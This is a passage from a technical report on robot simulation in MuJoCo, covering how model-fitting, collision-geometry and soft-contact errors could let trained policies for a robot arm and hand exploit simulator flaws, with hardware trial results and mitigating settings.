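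A simplified joint shows how this happens. Suppose a link has a mass of 1 kg concentrated 20 cm from the joint, and the motor delivers only 1/1.3 of the commanded torque. Holding the link level takes 1.96 N·m, so the command has to be 2.55 N·m. A fit without a torque factor can explain this command in several ways:

| Model | Command to hold the link | Inertia that the command has to accelerate |
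| --- | --- | --- |
| True link, weak motor | 2.55 N·m | 0.052 kg·m² |
| Mass raised to 1.3 kg | 2.55 N·m | 0.052 kg·m² |
| Center of mass moved out to 26 cm | 2.55 N·m | 0.068 kg·m² |

If the link is only 25 cm long, the third model places the center of mass beyond the link's end. The simulated arm holds still as well as it does in the other models, but it is 30 percent too sluggish in a fast swing.

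The second model matches the bare arm in both respects and predicts its movements perfectly, but it overestimates how much the arm can lift. With a command limit of 10 N·m, the real joint has 5.7 N·m left for a load after holding its own link, while the simulated joint has 7.5 N·m. At 40 cm from the joint, the real arm can hold about 1.5 kg and the simulated one about 1.9 kg. A policy trained in this model could learn to lift objects that are too heavy for the robot.

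A calibrated model can therefore be unrealistic, just as a realistic one can be uncalibrated. Its predictions are reliable for movements like those in the recording, and an optimizer may search well beyond them. Narrow confidence intervals don't exclude this problem, because they assume that the model's structure is right. Tighter bounds could have kept the centers of mass inside the links, but the fit would then have pushed against the bounds or distorted other parameters. (The toolbox reports which parameters end up at a bound, and Zakka treats this as a warning that the model is missing something.)

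Zakka trained no policy on either version of the YAM model, so the drift measures accuracy and not exploitation.

### The LEAP hand

Zakka and colleagues trained policies for the LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand with 16 joints. In Playground's task, the hand has to turn a 7 cm cube to one target orientation after another without dropping it.

They took a servo apart to find its armature. The rotor weighs 2 grams and has a radius of 4.12 millimetres, which gives an inertia of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ kg·m² if it is a uniform disk. The gear ratio is 288.35, so

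armature = 288.35² × 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0014 kg·m²

This armature is large for a finger. If the part beyond a joint weighs 30 grams and its mass sits 4 cm from the joint, its inertia is 0.000048 kg·m², about a thirtieth of the armature. Without armature, the same torque would accelerate the free finger about 30 times as fast, and a policy could flick the cube around in ways the real hand can't.

They could not measure friction as well, so they set it to 10 percent of the maximum torque and varied it heavily during training, together with the armature, the PD gains, the link masses and the cube's mass. They had to randomize the gains because the real servo receives a current command but doesn't measure the current it delivers.

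The policy trained for 200 million steps without torque limits, then for another 100 million with limits that match the hardware. As with the walking figures of Reda and colleagues, the extra strength probably makes a workable movement easier to find. However, the policy can also learn grips that need more torque than the hardware can produce, and it then has to unlearn them in the second stage. The second stage also introduced false readings of the cube's position, so the results don't show the separate effect of the torque limits.

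In ten trials on the real hand, the policy completed 3, 27, 8, 2, 15, 3, 4, 1, 3 and 5 rotations in a row before it dropped the cube or got stuck. The median is 3.5 and the mean 7.1. The two best trials account for 42 of the 71 rotations. The test was more lenient than the simulated task, as it accepted an orientation within 0.4 radians of the target instead of 0.1.

Trials most often ended because the cube became wedged between the fingers and the palm. Zakka and colleagues think that more accurate collision shapes and better camera coverage could reduce this. If the simulated collision shapes partly fill that gap, the simulated cube can't slide into it, and the policy never learns to avoid it. The policy might also have learned to rest the cube on the filled space, which would exploit a modeling error. The trial results are consistent with both explanations. Less often, the index finger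 and thumb locked together because the plastic hand flexed, which a model with rigid links doesn't reproduce.

### Pushing a block with the Panda

The same team trained a Franka Panda arm with its gripper closed to push a yoga block to a fixed position and orientation. The policy sets the torque of all seven joints 200 times per second, with no PD controller in between. The arm compensates for its own weight, and the simulation limits each joint to 8 N·m, roughly the torque Zakka and colleagues consider safe on the real arm.

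On the real arm, the policy succeeded in 30 of 35 trials (85.7 percent), where success meant ending within 3 cm and 10 degrees of the target. The median position error was 1.95 cm and the mean was 5.28 cm, so a few failed trials ended far from the target. These trials are better evidence than the simulated score because the team chose the version of the policy that had the highest success rate in simulation.

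During training, each action took effect 1 to 3 simulation steps late, and the observations were 6 to 12 steps old, or 30 to 60 milliseconds. The starting poses varied, and the block started further from its target after each success. Zakka and colleagues attribute the transfer to the delays and this gradual increase in difficulty. That is plausible, because a torque policy has no servo to correct it between decisions. But they report no runs with either factor removed, so nobody knows how many of the 30 successes depended on them.

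Early versions of the policy pushed the block so fast that the contact force exceeded the robot's limit, and the real arm paused. The simulation had no safety stop, so the policy wasn't penalized for pushing too fast. As with the OP3's knees, a torque limit doesn't cap the force of an impact. The team solved the problem by penalizing torque in the reward. They could also have added the safety stop to the simulation and ended the episode when it triggered.

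Another Panda policy used camera images to lift a small block and succeeded in all 12 real trials, though a policy with a true success rate of 80 percent would do the same about 7 percent of the time. To save computation, its simulation computed contacts only between the fingers and the block, a simplification like the Go1's feet-only collision. The simulated gripper could therefore have passed through the table. A delay of up to a quarter of a second before the gripper closed led the policy to grasp cautiously, which Zakka and colleagues found important for transfer.

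### Faults in a simulated grasp

None of these hardware results isolates an error in the physics engine, but examining a grasp directly can help do so. *Making the grasp honest* (2026) is one builder's notes on a MuJoCo model of the SO-101, a small hobby arm that picks up a toy boat. The builder found three faults by running short test programs rather than a trained policy.

The boat's collision geometry extended about 4 millimetres beyond parts of its visible hull. The builder had used CoACD to split the mesh into convex pieces, but had capped their number at 16, too few to follow the boat's curves. In simulation, the jaws would stop at this invisible surface and hold the boat. A policy could learn to close them only that far, and the real jaws would then never touch the boat.

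The boat also turned by 6.9 degrees in the jaws. Its coefficient of torsional friction, which resists twisting at a contact, was 0.05. As with the Go1's feet, the engine used the value with the higher priority, which was the gripper's 0.005. At a grip force of 10 N, the contact could resist a twist of only 0.05 N·m instead of 0.5 N·m.

The third fault was in the motors, which worked against each other at full torque in the arm's resting pose. Menagerie's file set the servo's position gain to 998, while the file published by the arm's designers set it to 17.8. With each file's torque limit, the joint reaches full torque when it is 0.17 degrees from its target in Menagerie's model and 10.8 degrees in the designers' model. A policy trained with the higher gain can learn to depend on the arm holding a position almost perfectly. The notes propose fitting the gain to recordings of the real arm,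 since neither file proves which value is right.

All three are errors in the robot and object files. The engine applied its rules correctly to wrong values, so better files would remove the errors.

### Errors that remain with a good robot file

MuJoCo 3.7.0, released on 14 April 2026, introduced an engine error. It used a new method to compute the rotation of free bodies, such as a cube in a robot's hand, which have no joints to anything else. According to MuJoCo's changelog, the method could add energy when the body was in contact with something, so version 3.8.1 restricted it on 11 May. The error affected the implicitfast integrator, which all Menagerie models use, and even a perfect model of the hand would not have prevented it. Version 3.11.0 replaced the method in July. Tumbling bodies now lose a little energy instead, according to its changelog.

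There is no report of a policy that learned to use this energy, and no published study appears to document a learned policy exploiting any contact error in MuJoCo with a realistic arm or hand. The evidence shows that such errors exist but doesn't show how often policies learn to exploit them.

Soft contact causes two further effects. The first is creep. A held object slides slowly even when the friction is strong enough to hold it, because the solver allows friction to give way a little, as it allows overlap. For one contact that carries the object's whole weight, MuJoCo's equations give a speed of roughly

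v ≈ g (1 − d) · (time constant) / 2

where g is gravity and d the impedance. With an impedance of 0.9 and the default time constant of 0.02 seconds, the object slides by about a centimetre per second. Several contacts share the load and slow it down. The friction coefficient doesn't appear in the formula, so raising it doesn't stop the creep. Something similar may happen in other engines. A user's post in NVIDIA's forum, *Stable grasping in Isaac Sim*, describes an object that slips from a simulated gripper even with a friction coefficient of 10, while the real gripper holds it firmly.

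Creep mostly makes grasping harder, so a policy gains little from it. The second effect, overlap between the fingers and the object, can help. When a force F presses a finger against an object of mass m, the resting-depth formula for soft contact gives approximately

depth ≈ (F / m)(1 − d) · (time constant)²

A 20 N grip on a 50-gram cube, with an impedance of 0.95, sinks each finger about 8 millimetres into the cube. The fingers can then close 16 millimetres further than a rigid cube would allow, and a policy could come to rely on that position.

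The depth is proportional to the grip force, so if the robot's file allows twice the real force, the fingers can sink in twice as far. A correct force limit reduces this engine effect but doesn't remove it, which makes model errors and engine errors harder to separate in grasping than the definitions suggest.

Engine updates can also change how an existing file behaves. Until version 3.9.0, a shape with a contact margin and gap of 0.1 metres each produced a force only when something touched it. Under the new definitions, the same shape produces a force from 10 centimetres away. Most files have a gap of zero and behave as before, but a gripper file with the old values could push objects without touching them.

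Another new setting invites exploits if a designer uses it carelessly. Version 3.11.0 lets a contact be sticky, with a friction limit of

μ (normal force + adhesion)

*Making the grasp honest* mentions adhesion as a less realistic way to stabilize a grasp when ordinary friction isn't enough. With a friction coefficient of 1 and an adhesion of 5 N, a finger that barely touches an object can hold half a kilogram, so a policy trained this way may never learn to squeeze.

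### Settings that reduce the faults

| Fault | Setting | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invisible margin around an object | a stricter CoACD accuracy threshold and no cap on the number of pieces | more shapes to check for contact |
| The same margin, on very curved objects | collision with the original surface, stored as a field of distances | MuJoCo's slowest type of collision, and it can miss contacts |
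| Object twists in the grip | torsional friction, set for that pair of shapes | one more friction force to solve at each contact |
| Object creeps | friction ten times stiffer than the normal contact, with elliptic friction cones and the Newton solver | a harder problem for the solver |
| Flat surfaces touch at too few points | several contacts per pair of convex shapes, the default since version 3.8.0 | little, according to MuJoCo |
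| Fingers sink into light objects | a shorter contact time constant | usually shorter simulation steps |

Halving the last setting, the time constant, cuts the overlap to a quarter, from 8 millimetres to 2 in the example. If the simulation step must also be halved, each simulated second of training takes twice as many steps. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the same trade-off between accuracy and computing time for simulators in general.

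Speed measurements are missing for most of these settings, but Playground's figures suggest why designers limit contact. On one A100 graphics card, the Panda's block-pushing task ran at about 487,000 steps per second and the LEAP hand's cube task at 76,000. The hand has more surfaces that can touch the cube, but it also has more joints, so contact explains only part of the difference.

### Comparing simulated and measured contact

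Even a robot file with good settings can't supply the right contact parameters for every object, because they depend on both materials. A rubber fingertip behaves differently on foam than on steel. MuJoCo's developers argue that a soft contact model needs many adjustable parameters for this reason, and that these parameters let users fit the model to measurements.

Fitting parameters is harder for contact than for a free joint. Kolev and Todorov, who worked on manipulation in MuJoCo, showed that contact parameters and the positions of the robot and object are difficult to estimate separately. If a camera misplaces a cube by a millimetre, the simulated finger may touch it too early or miss it, and the fit will wrongly adjust the friction or softness to compensate for the position error. They therefore estimated the movement and the parameters together.

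*Making the grasp honest* summarizes a test of IPC-GraspSim, which simulates soft jaws. It predicted the outcomes of 2,000 physical grasps with an F1 score of 0.85 (1 would be perfect), better than Isaac Gym and simpler analytic models. Treating the jaws as rigid was thus less accurate than letting them deform.

The other, SIMPLER, tested whether policies rank in the same order in simulation as on the real robot. When the simulated arm followed its commands less accurately, the ranking error rose from 0.031 to 0.100. Varying the objects' friction by a factor of 16 hardly changed the error. For those tasks, the motor response mattered more than the exact friction, which favors correcting an arm's gains and torque limits first. But the tasks didn't involve objects twisting in the grip. SIMPLER also evaluated only policies trained outside the simulator, so they couldn't adapt to its faults.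 A policy trained in the simulator could still exploit a wrong friction value that leaves the ranking of these other policies unchanged.
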